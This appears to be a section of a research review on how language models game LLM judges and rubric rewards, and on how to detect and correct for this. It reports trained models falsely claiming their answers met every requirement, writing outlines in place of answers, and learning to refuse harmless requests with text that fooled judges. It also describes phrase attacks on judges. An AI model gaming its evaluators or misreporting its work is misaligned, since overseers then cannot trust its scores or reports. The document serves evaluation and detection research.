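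Hiding a rubric's criteria doesn't add any that are missing. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repair rubrics before training begins. A language model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, such as one that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but puts it in Asia. In separate steps, the same model confirms the fault and revises the rubric to catch it. Models trained with the repaired rubrics led in 13 of 15 comparisons on three benchmarks. But GPT-4.1 judged all three benchmarks, so the lead may partly reflect learned habits that GPT-4.1 overrates.

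### What training does to a benchmark score

Training a model on a judge or rubric like the benchmark's changes what its benchmark score means, so a validation study of models without such training can't show how well the score tracks quality for a model with it. In the main comparison in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, Qwen3 4B scored 31.9 on HealthBench after rubric training, while Qwen3 8B scored 31.4 without it. The two would look equally good on a leaderboard, and readers wouldn't see that the 4B model had lost more than half its score on the physicians' criteria.

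Some researchers now train and test models on rubrics from the same benchmark. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses 4,000 HealthBench conversations for training and the other 1,000 for testing. *MetaRubric* (2026) trains on the official criteria for conversations outside HealthBench-Hard and tests on HealthBench-Hard. As with tuned prompts, separate test conversations guard against memorisation but not against gaps that the training and test criteria share. If the criteria don't penalise rambling or buried advice in the training conversations, they probably don't in the test conversations either.

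Scoring the trained model with a different judge doesn't guarantee protection either. When the Meta and Yale researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on scores from a small judge that reasoned before scoring, the model learned to refuse harmless requests and add text that led judges to rate the refusal as correct. It did this in all of the more than 100 answers the researchers inspected. Scores from a second judge, GPT-OSS-120B, rose along with the training judge's, which would usually be taken as a sign of real improvement. Changing GPT-OSS-120B's prompt to target the trick didn't stop it from working.

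The same model scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 is the judge, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below o3 (92.4%). The trick worked even though the benchmark used different prompts and pairwise comparison instead of pointwise scoring. It was less effective on the benchmark's hard prompts, where the model scored 39.1%. Another Llama model, trained on a pairwise judge, learned a related trick and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, even with style control.

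This also makes the strong judge's good results in Mahmoud and colleagues' study less reassuring, because that judge was GPT-OSS-120B too. Their main runs lasted fewer than 500 steps, whereas the Llama model's scores rose slowly at first and jumped only somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000. The two set-ups differ too much to compare step counts directly, and a judge that checks a rubric may be harder to game than one that gives a single overall score. But a judge that works for a few hundred steps could still fail later in training, so a developer who trains for longer would have to check it again.

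## How can gaming be detected?

The easiest checks for gaming need only the benchmark and some answers that developers know should score high or low. Other checks need a model's submitted answers, a second round of grading, training logs, or human readers.

### Answers that should fail

Evaluators can test a benchmark by submitting answers that should score close to its minimum, such as the same text for every question, an answer to a different question or an answer cut off after its first sentence. This test would have exposed the judges that accepted a colon as a correct solution. It would have exposed the null models' trick only if one of the repeated texts had imitated the judge's prompt, so the test set should include known attacks as well as harmless nonsense.

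The lowest score isn't always zero. The rubric formula in the previous section gives credit for each undesirable thing that an answer avoids. In the invented fever rubric, a blank answer would earn 5 of the 25 points, or 0.20, for not recommending aspirin. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, use a formula that divides by the positive weights alone:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,g_k}{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k}$$

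Under this formula, a blank answer to the fever question scores 0. A blank answer can even score below 0, because a rubric can deduct points for leaving something out. One HealthBench criterion takes five points off a reply about neck pain that doesn't advise getting help if symptoms worsen. Developers should therefore work out what a blank answer should score under the rubric before checking the judge's score.

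A short run of correct rejections doesn't prove much. If a judge rejects all of $n$ bad answers, its true rate of accepting bad answers could still be as high as about $3/n$, so 100 rejections are compatible with a rate of 3%.

A judge's score should stay the same when a rewrite keeps the answer's meaning, for example by turning a list into prose or reordering independent points. Besides the average change, developers should count how often a rewrite raises the score by more than noise would, because a search like BITE's keeps only the edits that help. If repeated scores for one answer have a standard deviation of $s$, and the judge scores each version $m$ times, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2/m}$. With $s = 0.5$ and eight scores each, that is 0.25, so noise alone should rarely raise the score by more than half a point.

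A judge that gives every answer a 7 would pass this test, so developers also need to check that scores fall when they damage an answer, for example by deleting a vital step, reversing a conclusion or multiplying a dose by ten. The medical rubrics would have failed this check, because scores fell by only 0.9 points when researchers deleted an answer's most important advice.

Some faults are visible in the scores themselves. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) first checks for scores that are missing, off the scale, duplicated or constant. Checking for constant scores would have caught the broken judge prompt that Wahi's optimiser selected, for which the software filled in a 3 for every rating.

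DeShong and colleagues had five judges score two small models that coach dental hygiene students. Granite-4.1-8B led Qwen3-8B in 29 of 35 combinations of judge and measure, but part of its lead came from Qwen answers that were cut off. Incomplete answers deserve lower scores, but those scores may reflect a length setting rather than the quality of Qwen's coaching. No dental hygiene expert graded the answers, and DeShong and colleagues note that judges can pass all these checks, agree with one another and still share a bias.

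### Tasks that cannot be done

Tasks with no honest solution can help detect gaming, because any answer that claims to solve one is wrong. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses 169 such tasks to test rubrics written by language models. Each task supplies a few documents and asks for a conclusion they can't support. In one, the documents report no trials of ivermectin for preventing COVID-19 infection, but the task asks for a single percentage for the chance that the drug prevents the disease's outcomes. An honest answer would say that the documents don't give this number.

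The test has four steps:

1. A model writes a rubric from the question and the documents. Its prompt doesn't mention that a task may be impossible.
2. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as high as possible.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores this answer and a prepared honest answer against the rubric.
4. Claude Opus 5 checks the designed answer against a certificate, which lists the claims that an answer may and may not make.

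The rubric fails if the designed answer breaks the certificate but still scores at least as high as the honest one. For the ivermectin task, Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", as if a lack of trials showed that the drug had no effect. The designed answer scored 100 and the honest one scored 36.

Qin and colleagues tested eleven rubric writers on 150 of the tasks and on a harder set of 45. The table shows how often some of their rubrics failed, along with two comparison rubrics:

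| Source of the rubric | 150 tasks | 45 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 10% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 67% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 17% | 69% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 26% | 82% |
| One generic rubric for every task | – | 64% |
| Rubrics based on the certificates | – | 0% |

Qin and colleagues chose as hard tasks those on which the rubrics of at least two of three reference models had already failed, which partly explains the high failure rates. When three of the models wrote new rubrics for the same tasks, their failure rates fell by 8 to 16 points. The 0% result is also less impressive than it looks, because the rubric and the final check used the same certificate.

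The generic rubric was deliberately bad: it rewarded decisive, well-cited answers and penalised hedging. Seven of the eleven models wrote rubrics that failed more often than it did. Qin and colleagues suggest that an attacker can learn from detailed criteria exactly which false claim to make.

A rubric could pass the impossible tasks by rewarding refusal everywhere. To check for this, Qin and colleagues added 48 similar-looking tasks that do have an answer. With rubrics from three Claude models, the correct answer beat both an unnecessary refusal and a confident wrong answer in all 144 cases. But the generic rubric, which was known to be bad, also made no mistakes in 36 cases, so passing this control shows only that a rubric isn't grossly biased towards refusal. It is useful to run a known bad rubric through a control to see how much the control can detect.

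Rubrics that fail against an attacker can still work on ordinary answers. For 18 of the hard tasks, Qin and colleagues had a model write five answers without seeing the rubric, then used the rubric to score them. In all 13 tasks with at least one honest answer, the highest-scoring answer was honest. The other five tasks had no honest answers. The sample is small, but the result shows why developers need to test a rubric against answers written to exploit it.

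### Inspecting a submitted answer

Once a model has submitted its answers, a filter can look for text that seems out of place. The simplest one uses perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of $N$ tokens,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(x_i \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

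Raina, Liusie and Gales tried using perplexity to detect their four-word phrases and report "some success". This can work because the phrases are likely to be odd strings of words. Their search builds each phrase one word at a time, trying every word in a vocabulary and keeping the one that raises the score most, regardless of grammar.

Perplexity is based on an average over all the tokens in a text, so a short inserted phrase can have little effect on the perplexity of a long answer. Suppose ordinary tokens have an average log-probability of −3, which gives a perplexity of 20, and four inserted tokens average −10. Adding them raises the perplexity of a 60-token summary to about 31, but that of a 600-token answer to only about 21. Measuring perplexity over short stretches of text would make the phrase easier to find, but it would also flag more chemical names, computer code and unusual verse.

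Fluent text passes a perplexity filter because language models assign it a high probability. When a model rewrites an answer to sound more cheerful or authoritative, it uses likely words, so the result may have a lower perplexity than an honest human answer. The hand-written null-model text also passed a perplexity filter.

Another option is to ask a language model whether an answer contains an attempt to manipulate the judge. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) compared several defences and found that this one offered a better balance between stopping attacks and keeping the judge useful, though it required one extra call per answer. However, the detecting model reads the same text as the judge, so it may be fooled too.

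Any filter that runs on every answer will flag some honest ones. Suppose it catches 90% of gamed answers and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If 2% of answers are gamed, only about 27% of the flagged answers are gamed. Automatically rejecting flagged answers would mostly reject honest ones, so it makes more sense to grade the flagged answers again.

### Grading the same answers again

*OPD Before RL* gives an example of what a second grading can reveal. Wang, Shi and colleagues trained a small Qwen2.5 model to imitate answers that a large model had written with the rubric in view, then trained it further on rubric scores from Qwen3-32B. Increasingly, the small model wrote that its answers met the requirements when they did not. When asked to derive a formula in statistical physics, it wrote that its answer contained the full derivation, was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria,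 and the judge gave it full marks. An answer from another model that set out actual formulas scored 0.648.

A search for typical phrases flagged 3,082 of the model's 4,096 answers after 600 training steps. The same judge then regraded the flagged answers, with new instructions to give no credit for claims of correctness alone and to quote the text that met each content criterion. The mean score for all 4,096 answers fell from 0.830 to 0.422. Removing credit where quotations were missing or empty lowered it to 0.404, so the new instructions accounted for nearly all of the drop.

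This shows that the judge could detect many of the empty claims when prompted to look for them. But the stricter prompt may also have lowered the scores of good answers, which would explain some of the fall. Wang, Shi and colleagues compare the result with a second model that they had prepared differently before the same kind of training, whose score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. That comparison can't rule out excessive strictness, because the phrase search flagged only 1.7% of the second model's answers and the rest kept their old scores. The model's mean score could therefore hardly have fallen by more than 0.017, whatever the new prompt did. Regrading a random sample of unflagged answers from both models would be a fairer test.

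The score may also depend on the grader. In a separate evaluation, GPT-4o-mini, also told to ignore empty claims, graded every answer to 500 science questions. Models trained by the same method as the one that fell to 0.404 scored 0.682 and 0.815, depending on size. Those models may come from an earlier point in training, before the empty claims had spread, or GPT-4o-mini may have been more lenient.

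In another run, the model learned to write outlines instead of answers. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it wrote instructions to provide a quantitative example and discuss the performance implications, and it scored 30 out of 30. Wang, Shi and colleagues flagged answers with at least five bullet points that began with words such as "Discuss" or "Provide". The rule flagged 42.6% of the answers, and regrading lowered the mean score from 0.677 to 0.362. They acknowledge that the rule can also flag good practical advice, which often consists of instructions.

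A new prompt helps only with a weakness that someone has already noticed. For unknown weaknesses, a judge from another family may be more useful, because it would expose a trick that works on only one model. For example, null-model text written for GPT-4 had almost no success with Llama 3 70B as the judge. But, like a tuned prompt, a second judge can't reveal a bias that both judges share, such as the one that let refusals fool both a small training judge and GPT-OSS-120B. Judges from different families are less likely to share biases, but no family is a safe choice in itself. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* tested ten judge models and found no family that was robust throughout.

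Disagreement between judges doesn't show which one is right. Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics and 45 designed answers fixed and changed only the model that checked the answers against the certificates. The failure rate was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6-sol. All three models flagged the 15 answers that Opus flagged, so those are the safest to count as failures. But this agreement isn't independent confirmation, because all three models used the same certificates, and an audit found faults in some of the material. One of the benchmark's developers had agreed with Opus on 38 of 40 other answers. That gives Opus some support, but a single rater who never saw the disputed answers can't settle which model judged them correctly.

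### Planting a bias to date the hacking

Regrading can show that a model has learned to game its judge, but not when it began. Dating the start is hard because nobody knows the true quality of the answers or all the judge's biases. Wang and colleagues, whose decomposition separates a judge's score into quality, bias and noise, get around this with a test environment called CHERRL. They take an ordinary judge and add a bias of their own:

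$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

A second judge sets $b$ to 1 if the answer contains a chosen feature and to 0 otherwise. The model trains on $J_{\text{biased}}$, while the researchers record $J_{\text{clean}}$. If 20% of answers contain the feature, the two scores differ by 0.10 on average.

The features were particular words, a fixed three-part format, a tone of warm wishes and reassurance, and praise for the answer itself. Wang and colleagues planted each one in two kinds of training data, VerInstruct (tasks with detailed instructions) and HealthBench. All eight resulting runs trained Qwen3-4B and used Qwen3.5-27B as both judges.

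They date the onset of hacking to the first step at which two signals are both high: the average gap between the scores and the share of top-scoring answers that contain the feature. Since any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they try 12 combinations, with gaps from 0.08 to 0.12 and shares from 15% to 30%. They take the onset to be the step that most combinations give, and the range runs from the earliest result to the latest.

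Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The table also shows two runs without a planted bias. The related benchmark is IFBench, which tests instruction-following, for the VerInstruct models and HealthBench for the others.

| Training data and planted bias | Onset step (range) | Odds ratio | Related benchmark | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, none | – | – | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 | 23.7 | 10.5 |
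| VerInstruct, format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 | 27.3 | 7.0 |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| HealthBench, none | – | – | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | 36.1 | 8.5 |
| HealthBench, words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | 44.4 | 10.5 |
| HealthBench, tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 | 43.2 | 10.7 |

Wang and colleagues saw no hacking when they planted the tone bias in VerInstruct or the format bias in HealthBench. They suspect the model rarely produced these features there, so training seldom rewarded them. The model might have found them in a longer run. A judge can therefore have a serious bias that does not show up in a whole training run.

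The odds ratio measures how strongly the feature was associated with success at the task in the first 60 steps, before any hacking. If the feature appears in 10 of 100 successful answers and 17 of 100 unsuccessful ones, the odds are 10/90 and 17/83, and their ratio is 0.54. A ratio of 1 means no association. Wang and colleagues found that hacking started later when the ratio was lower. Their explanation is that when a feature occurs mostly in failed answers, learning the task makes it rarer, which delays the discovery that it earns a bonus.

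The pattern fits, but there were only six runs. The rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is −0.83, which narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for significance. The self-praise runs had the two lowest ratios and the two latest onsets, so something else about self-praise could be responsible. Hacking started late when a feature was associated with failure. But none of the ratios is far above 1, so the results can't show how early hacking would start if a feature were strongly associated with success, as thoroughness and length often are.

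After the onset, hacking spread faster when the model could more easily produce the feature. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B used the required words every time but produced the required format only 66% of the time. The format bias was the only one that spread slowly, taking about 140 steps to grow from a 20% share to 30%, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0.

Scores on the related benchmarks were 3 to 11 points lower with a planted bias than without one. On Arena-Hard, the average score fell by only 0.1 points, and three of the six hacked models scored higher than the models trained without a planted bias. Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's judge favored the hacked answers. The scores are also so low that real changes would be hard to see. With 500 prompts and a win rate of about 10%, the sampling error alone is around 1.3 points. Either way, a stable score on a general judged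 benchmark isn't evidence that training has gone well.

CHERRL's clean judge lacks the planted bias but still has any other biases of Qwen3.5-27B. The planted bonus is also probably larger and simpler than most natural biases. The onset dates are best treated as a known target for testing detectors.

### Finding the onset from training logs

Wang and colleagues used these dates to test a detection agent, a language model with tools that read and analyse training logs. It has access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and overall scores from each step, but not the clean score or the planted bias. The agent compares answers from early and late in training, forms a hypothesis about what changed, and measures how common the change is at several steps. It then searches more closely around the point where the change starts to spread. It doesn't need a panel of judges, as the exploitation rate does,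 or the model's probabilities, as the self-internalisation gap does.

They compared it with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, running on several models, and with a simpler monitor that reads a few samples from each of 16 steps in isolation:

| Detector | Hacked runs detected | Average distance from onset |
|---|---|---|
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 20 steps |
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 6 of 6 | 28 steps |
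| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 33 steps |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet | 6 of 6 | 45 steps |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus | 6 of 6 | 46 steps |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku | 6 of 6 | 70 steps |
| Step-by-step monitor | 3 of 6 | 72 steps |

With Qwen3.5-plus, the agent's date fell within the onset range in four runs and was five or six steps early in the other two. The agent cost about five cents per run. The simple monitor's failures show that a friendly closing line looks normal in any single answer and becomes suspicious only when nearly every answer starts to end that way.

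The agent's lead over Claude Code is less certain. When both used Qwen3.5-plus, the agent's entire lead came from the VerInstruct run that rewarded particular words, where Claude Code's estimate was 104 steps late. Across the other five runs, Claude Code's estimates were slightly closer. The agent also sometimes misidentified the cause. It dated the HealthBench tone bias to within seven steps but described it as padding with comments about the answer.

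All six test runs contained hacking, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a clean run. The two runs where no hacking appeared would have been a natural first test of this. The agent also worked on complete logs after training had ended, which made the change easier to recognise. It may be less accurate when a developer needs a warning during training.

### Blind reading of the top answers

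Human readers can notice a problem that nobody has written into a rubric, a filter or a detector. They should start with the highest-scoring answers, because a search or training run favours these and because a rare but serious bias is much more common among them than in a random sample. Reading 30 of the top answers gives a 96% chance of seeing a trick at least once if 10% of them share it, but only a 26% chance if 1% do.

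The readers shouldn't know an answer's score, which model wrote it or when in training it appeared. Wang and colleagues hid these details when they checked their onset dates. Five of them independently rated the planted feature as absent, emerging or dominant in 120 answers from before, around and after the onset in four runs. All five gave the same rating to 85 of the answers, and at least three agreed on every answer. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.90, compared with 0.09 for the law students who rated legal assessments.

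The five readers who agreed knew which feature to look for and had practised on examples, so people might not find an unknown trick as reliably. An audit for unknown tricks could begin by having people compare answers to the same prompts from early and late in training and describe what has changed. Once they have a candidate feature, they can define it and count it blind. Wang and colleagues recommend looking for a period when the feature is rare, a period when it spreads, and a later period when it still earns high scores. People who read only the final answers can't tell whether the model learned a habit in training or always had it.

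Even this pattern could reflect a real improvement, because a model that learns to show its working will produce longer answers that score higher. Wang, Shi and colleagues read the longer answers from their better-performing models and found that the extra text included intermediate steps, stated assumptions and checks of units. A filter for length would have flagged these answers along with the padded ones.

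Top-scoring answers can look overrated even when nobody has gamed the benchmark, because high scores tend to be partly luck. Auditors should therefore compare the gap between judge and human scores on the trained model's top answers with the gap on equally high-scoring answers from the model before training.

Good organisation can also deserve credit. To check, auditors can turn an answer's headings and lists into plain paragraphs and ask people which version they would rather use. If most choose the original, the judge was right to give it some extra credit, though perhaps not as much as it received.

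## How should judged scores be corrected and reported?

Combining a judge's cheap grades on thousands of answers with careful human labels on a few hundred can give a much better estimate than the judge's raw score, provided that the answers people label are well chosen. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that most evaluation pipelines instead treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or apply rough fixes, such as combining verdicts from several prompts.

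### Correcting for the judge's error rates

For pass-or-fail grading, two numbers describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of good answers that it passes, and specificity, $q_0$, is the share of bad answers that it fails. If a model's true pass rate is $\theta$, the judge passes a share $q_1$ of the good answers and a share $1-q_0$ of the bad ones, so it reports

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

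Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They estimate the two rates from a calibration set of answers that both people and the judge have graded.

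Suppose a model's true pass rate is 50%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Out of 100 answers, the judge passes 45 of the 50 good ones and 15 of the 50 bad ones, so the judged pass rate is 60%. The correction gives $(0.60 + 0.70 - 1)/0.60$, or 50%, the true rate.

Now suppose a developer optimises the model against this judge. The true pass rate stays at 50%, but the bad answers become more convincing, and specificity falls to 0.4. The judge passes 45 good answers and 30 bad ones, so the judged pass rate is 75%. Correcting it with the old error rates gives $(0.75 + 0.70 - 1)/0.60$, which is also 75%. The correction has no effect because 75% happens to be the pass rate at which false passes and false failures would cancel out under the old error rates. If specificity fell further, to 0.2, the judged pass rate would be 85%, and the old correction would raise it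 to 92%.

The confidence interval allows for chance in the old calibration set, but not for a change in the judge's error rates since then. With 1,000 graded answers and a calibration set of 100 good and 100 bad ones, the formula that Lee and colleagues recommend gives an interval of about 66% to 86%, which excludes the true 50%.

The labels therefore have to come from the optimised system's own outputs. If people labelled 100 of its answers, they would find about 50 bad ones, of which the judge would have passed about 30 instead of the expected 15. With the new specificity of 0.40, the correction gives $(0.75 + 0.40 - 1)/0.30$, or 50% again.

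Lee and colleagues assume that error rates stay the same between calibration and testing, because evaluators normally use the same judge and prompt for both. Optimisation breaks this assumption even when the judge and prompt don't change.

### Borrowing error rates from another model

A judge's error rates can differ between the models it grades, even if nobody has optimised either one. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B grade answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to MMLU-Pro questions. Because the questions have known answers, he could compare each estimate with the truth.

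Gemma 3's true accuracy on biology questions was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's, but the raw verdicts from Mistral Large, the judge, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero.

The arithmetic explains why. When two models share the same error rates, subtracting one corrected score from the other gives

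$$\theta_A - \theta_B = \frac{p_A - p_B}{J}, \qquad J = q_0 + q_1 - 1$$

$J$, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. Dividing by a positive $J$ below 1 widens the gap between the models but never changes which model is ahead. A shared correction therefore can't fix a ranking the judge got wrong, and it makes the wrong ranking look more decisive.

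Mistral Large's $J$ was 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Correcting each model's score with the judge's error rates on that model's answers removed the false lead, but the interval for the difference, −63.5 to 52.8 points, was too wide to be useful.

Fiedler recommends estimating $J$ separately for each model and checking whether the values differ, but passing this check isn't enough to justify a shared correction. In mathematics, the interval for the difference in Mistral Large's $J$ included zero but was wide enough to allow a difference of 0.25. The two models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

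### Prediction-powered inference

Another method avoids error rates altogether. The judge grades all of a system's answers, and people label a random sample of them. The sample shows how much the judge's average differs from people's, and the evaluator adjusts the judge's overall average accordingly. This is prediction-powered inference. A refined version, PPI++, uses the formula

$$\hat\theta = \bar H_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\left(\bar J_{\text{all}} - \bar J_{\text{sample}}\right)$$

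where $\bar H_{\text{sample}}$ is the average human score on the labelled sample, and $\bar J_{\text{sample}}$ and $\bar J_{\text{all}}$ are the judge's average scores on the sample and on all answers. The weight $\lambda$ controls how much the judge contributes. Setting it to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. PPI++ chooses the value that makes the estimate most precise. Since the method uses only averages, it also works for grades out of ten.

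Suppose the judge passes 75% of the optimised system's answers overall. In a random sample of 100, it passes 78 and people pass 51. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is $0.51 + 0.75 - 0.78$, or 48%.

The table compares the methods for the invented judge before and after optimisation. Each figure is the standard error in percentage points, assuming that the true pass rate is 50%, that people label a random sample of 100 of the system's own answers, and that the judge grades a very large number of answers.

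| Judge | Human labels alone | Error-rate correction | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity 0.7 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 4.0 |
| Specificity 0.4 | 5.0 | 13.5 | 4.7 |

The error-rate correction is less precise here than ignoring the judge and using the human labels alone, because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and discards the share of labelled answers that people passed. PPI++ also uses that share. With the original judge, it makes 100 labels as informative as about 160 used alone, but after optimisation they are only as informative as about 114.

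Lee and colleagues found a similar limitation on Chatbot Arena votes, where none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the error-rate correction to beat the same number of human labels used alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval. By their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be above about 85% for the correction to beat human labels alone.

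They still prefer the error-rate correction because, unlike prediction-powered inference, it remains unbiased when the calibration answers have a different pass rate from the test answers. This helps when evaluators have to reuse old labels and the judge's error rates are stable. Optimising against the judge changes those error rates, so the correction loses this advantage in the cases that matter most for gaming. If the calibration answers are a random sample of the system's own answers, both methods are valid and PPI++ is more precise.

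PPI++ can't correct the scores from a very poor judge either. In Fiedler's biology comparison, it correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7. The true lead was 4.8 points, which is outside that interval.

Adjusting scores for answer length requires no human labels, but it can make the scores less accurate. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that the adjustment helped on LLMBar, where length was misleading, but hurt on SummEval, where longer summaries also had higher human ratings. It also hurt slightly on a third dataset, Nectar, but GPT-4 produced Nectar's reference rankings and may itself overrate longer answers. A human-labelled sample can show whether the adjustment helps on a given benchmark.

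### How many labels a judge can save

Savings are also limited beyond the example in the table. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) studied methods that remove a judge's bias by treating human labels as the truth. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, they proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such method can reduce the number of human labels needed for the same precision by more than half.

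If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's pass-or-fail verdicts and the correct ones, PPI++ needs a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of the human labels that would be needed without the judge. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and 90% of the judge's verdicts are correct. Among 100 answers, ten are bad and the judge makes ten mistakes. At best, it catches every bad answer and wrongly fails ten good ones. Then $\rho^2$ is 0.44, so the evaluator still needs 56 labels instead of 100. If both accuracies are 75%, the largest possible reduction in labels is a third. It approaches one half only as both accuracies approach 100%.

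The limit applies to one of the most common uses of judged benchmarks, in which an existing model grades a newer and possibly better one. A judge that is clearly stronger than the model it grades, or that has a correct reference answer, could save more. In their experiments, Dorner and colleagues found even smaller savings than the limit allows.

### When a judge may replace a human rater

Evaluators often want to know whether they can use a judge instead of hiring another rater. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this into a statistical test. It needs at least three human raters and roughly 50 to 100 randomly chosen items:

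1. Leave out one rater.
2. For each item, check whether the judge or the left-out rater agrees more closely with the remaining raters.
3. Calculate how often the judge does at least as well as the left-out rater, and how often the rater does at least as well as the judge.
4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the rater's share minus an allowance, $\varepsilon$.
5. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

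The allowance exists because people cost more than LLMs. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers.

This makes the test more lenient than its name suggests. Suppose a judge agrees with the other experts better than each expert does on 20 of 100 items, worse on 25, and equally well on 55. The judge does at least as well on 75% of items and the expert on 80%. The judge does worse than every expert slightly more often than it does better, but it still passes because the five-point gap is significantly smaller than the 20-point allowance. Passing therefore means that the judge is probably not much worse than another rater, which may be good enough for a cheap first screening but not for deciding between two models with similar scores.

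Six LLMs from 2024 took the test on ten datasets. At least one passed on nine of them with some form of prompting, but none passed on MT-Bench. On SummEval, none passed until the prompt included four examples with human scores. Judges rarely pass when the human raters disagree a lot, so a failure doesn't always mean the judge is poor. MT-Bench's experts agreed with one another only 66% of the time.

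The original test works best when the same people rate the same items, but crowdsourcing projects often have many people rating a few items each. *AltRA-Test* (2026) does not need shared raters. It repeatedly draws small panels of human ratings, replaces one rating with the LLM judge's, and checks whether agreement within the panel falls by more than an acceptable amount. About 100 items are often enough. LLMs passed in roughly half of the set-ups, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

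A judge that passed either test on ordinary answers would have to take it again on answers from a model trained against it.

### The Minimum Viable Validation Protocol

Norman and colleagues end their study of 21 judges with five steps to take before using one:

1. Report Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha next to raw agreement, and treat it as the main figure.
2. Judge every pair in both orders and report the position bias.
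3. Run the evaluation at least three times at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, and report test-retest reliability. Stored responses must be switched off, or the judge could simply return its old verdicts.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers.
5. If test-retest reliability is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

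These steps require few resources and would have shown that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash are consistent but biased. The fifth step is rather permissive, though, because it allows a position bias just below 0.10, which means that one position wins almost 60% of the time. The protocol also sets no minimum kappa.

The protocol's main gap is that every step uses existing benchmark answers, none of which were written to game the judge. A judge could pass all five steps and still accept an empty answer, follow a fake comparison embedded in an answer or reward an invented citation. The protocol doesn't test whether a judge gives higher scores to answers from its own model family, or whether it can distinguish a near miss from a well-played persona. It also can't show whether the rubric omits something important, or how the judge behaves after a prompt or model has been optimised against it. Negative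 controls would cover some of the simple attacks. An optimised system also needs human labels on a random sample of its own answers.

A report could then give both the judge's result and the correction. For the invented system, it might list the judge's pass rate of 75% on 1,000 answers, the human pass rate of 50% on a random 100 of them, and the estimated true pass rate of 50%, plus or minus about 9 points. It would also give the judge's sensitivity of 0.9 and specificity of 0.4 on the 100 labelled answers. Readers could then see that the judge overrates this system by about 25 points, which the corrected score alone would not show.

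Fiedler adds that researchers should report the correction method, whether models shared a calibration set, and which kinds of randomness the interval covers. He advises making a weaker claim when the checks look bad, instead of choosing the method that gives the most favourable number.

### Judge drift and changes of judge

A judge that doesn't change can still lose agreement with people after launch because the cases it scores have changed. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) calls this judge drift. For example, new users might ask different questions, or a company might change its policy.

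Researchers tested whether regularly rewriting the judge's prompt could keep it accurate. The judge, GPT-5.4-nano, scored 500 turns of online-shopping conversations on a scale from 1 to 5. At intervals, an optimiser revised the judge's prompt using human ratings of earlier turns. After turn 214, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of scores that people had given.

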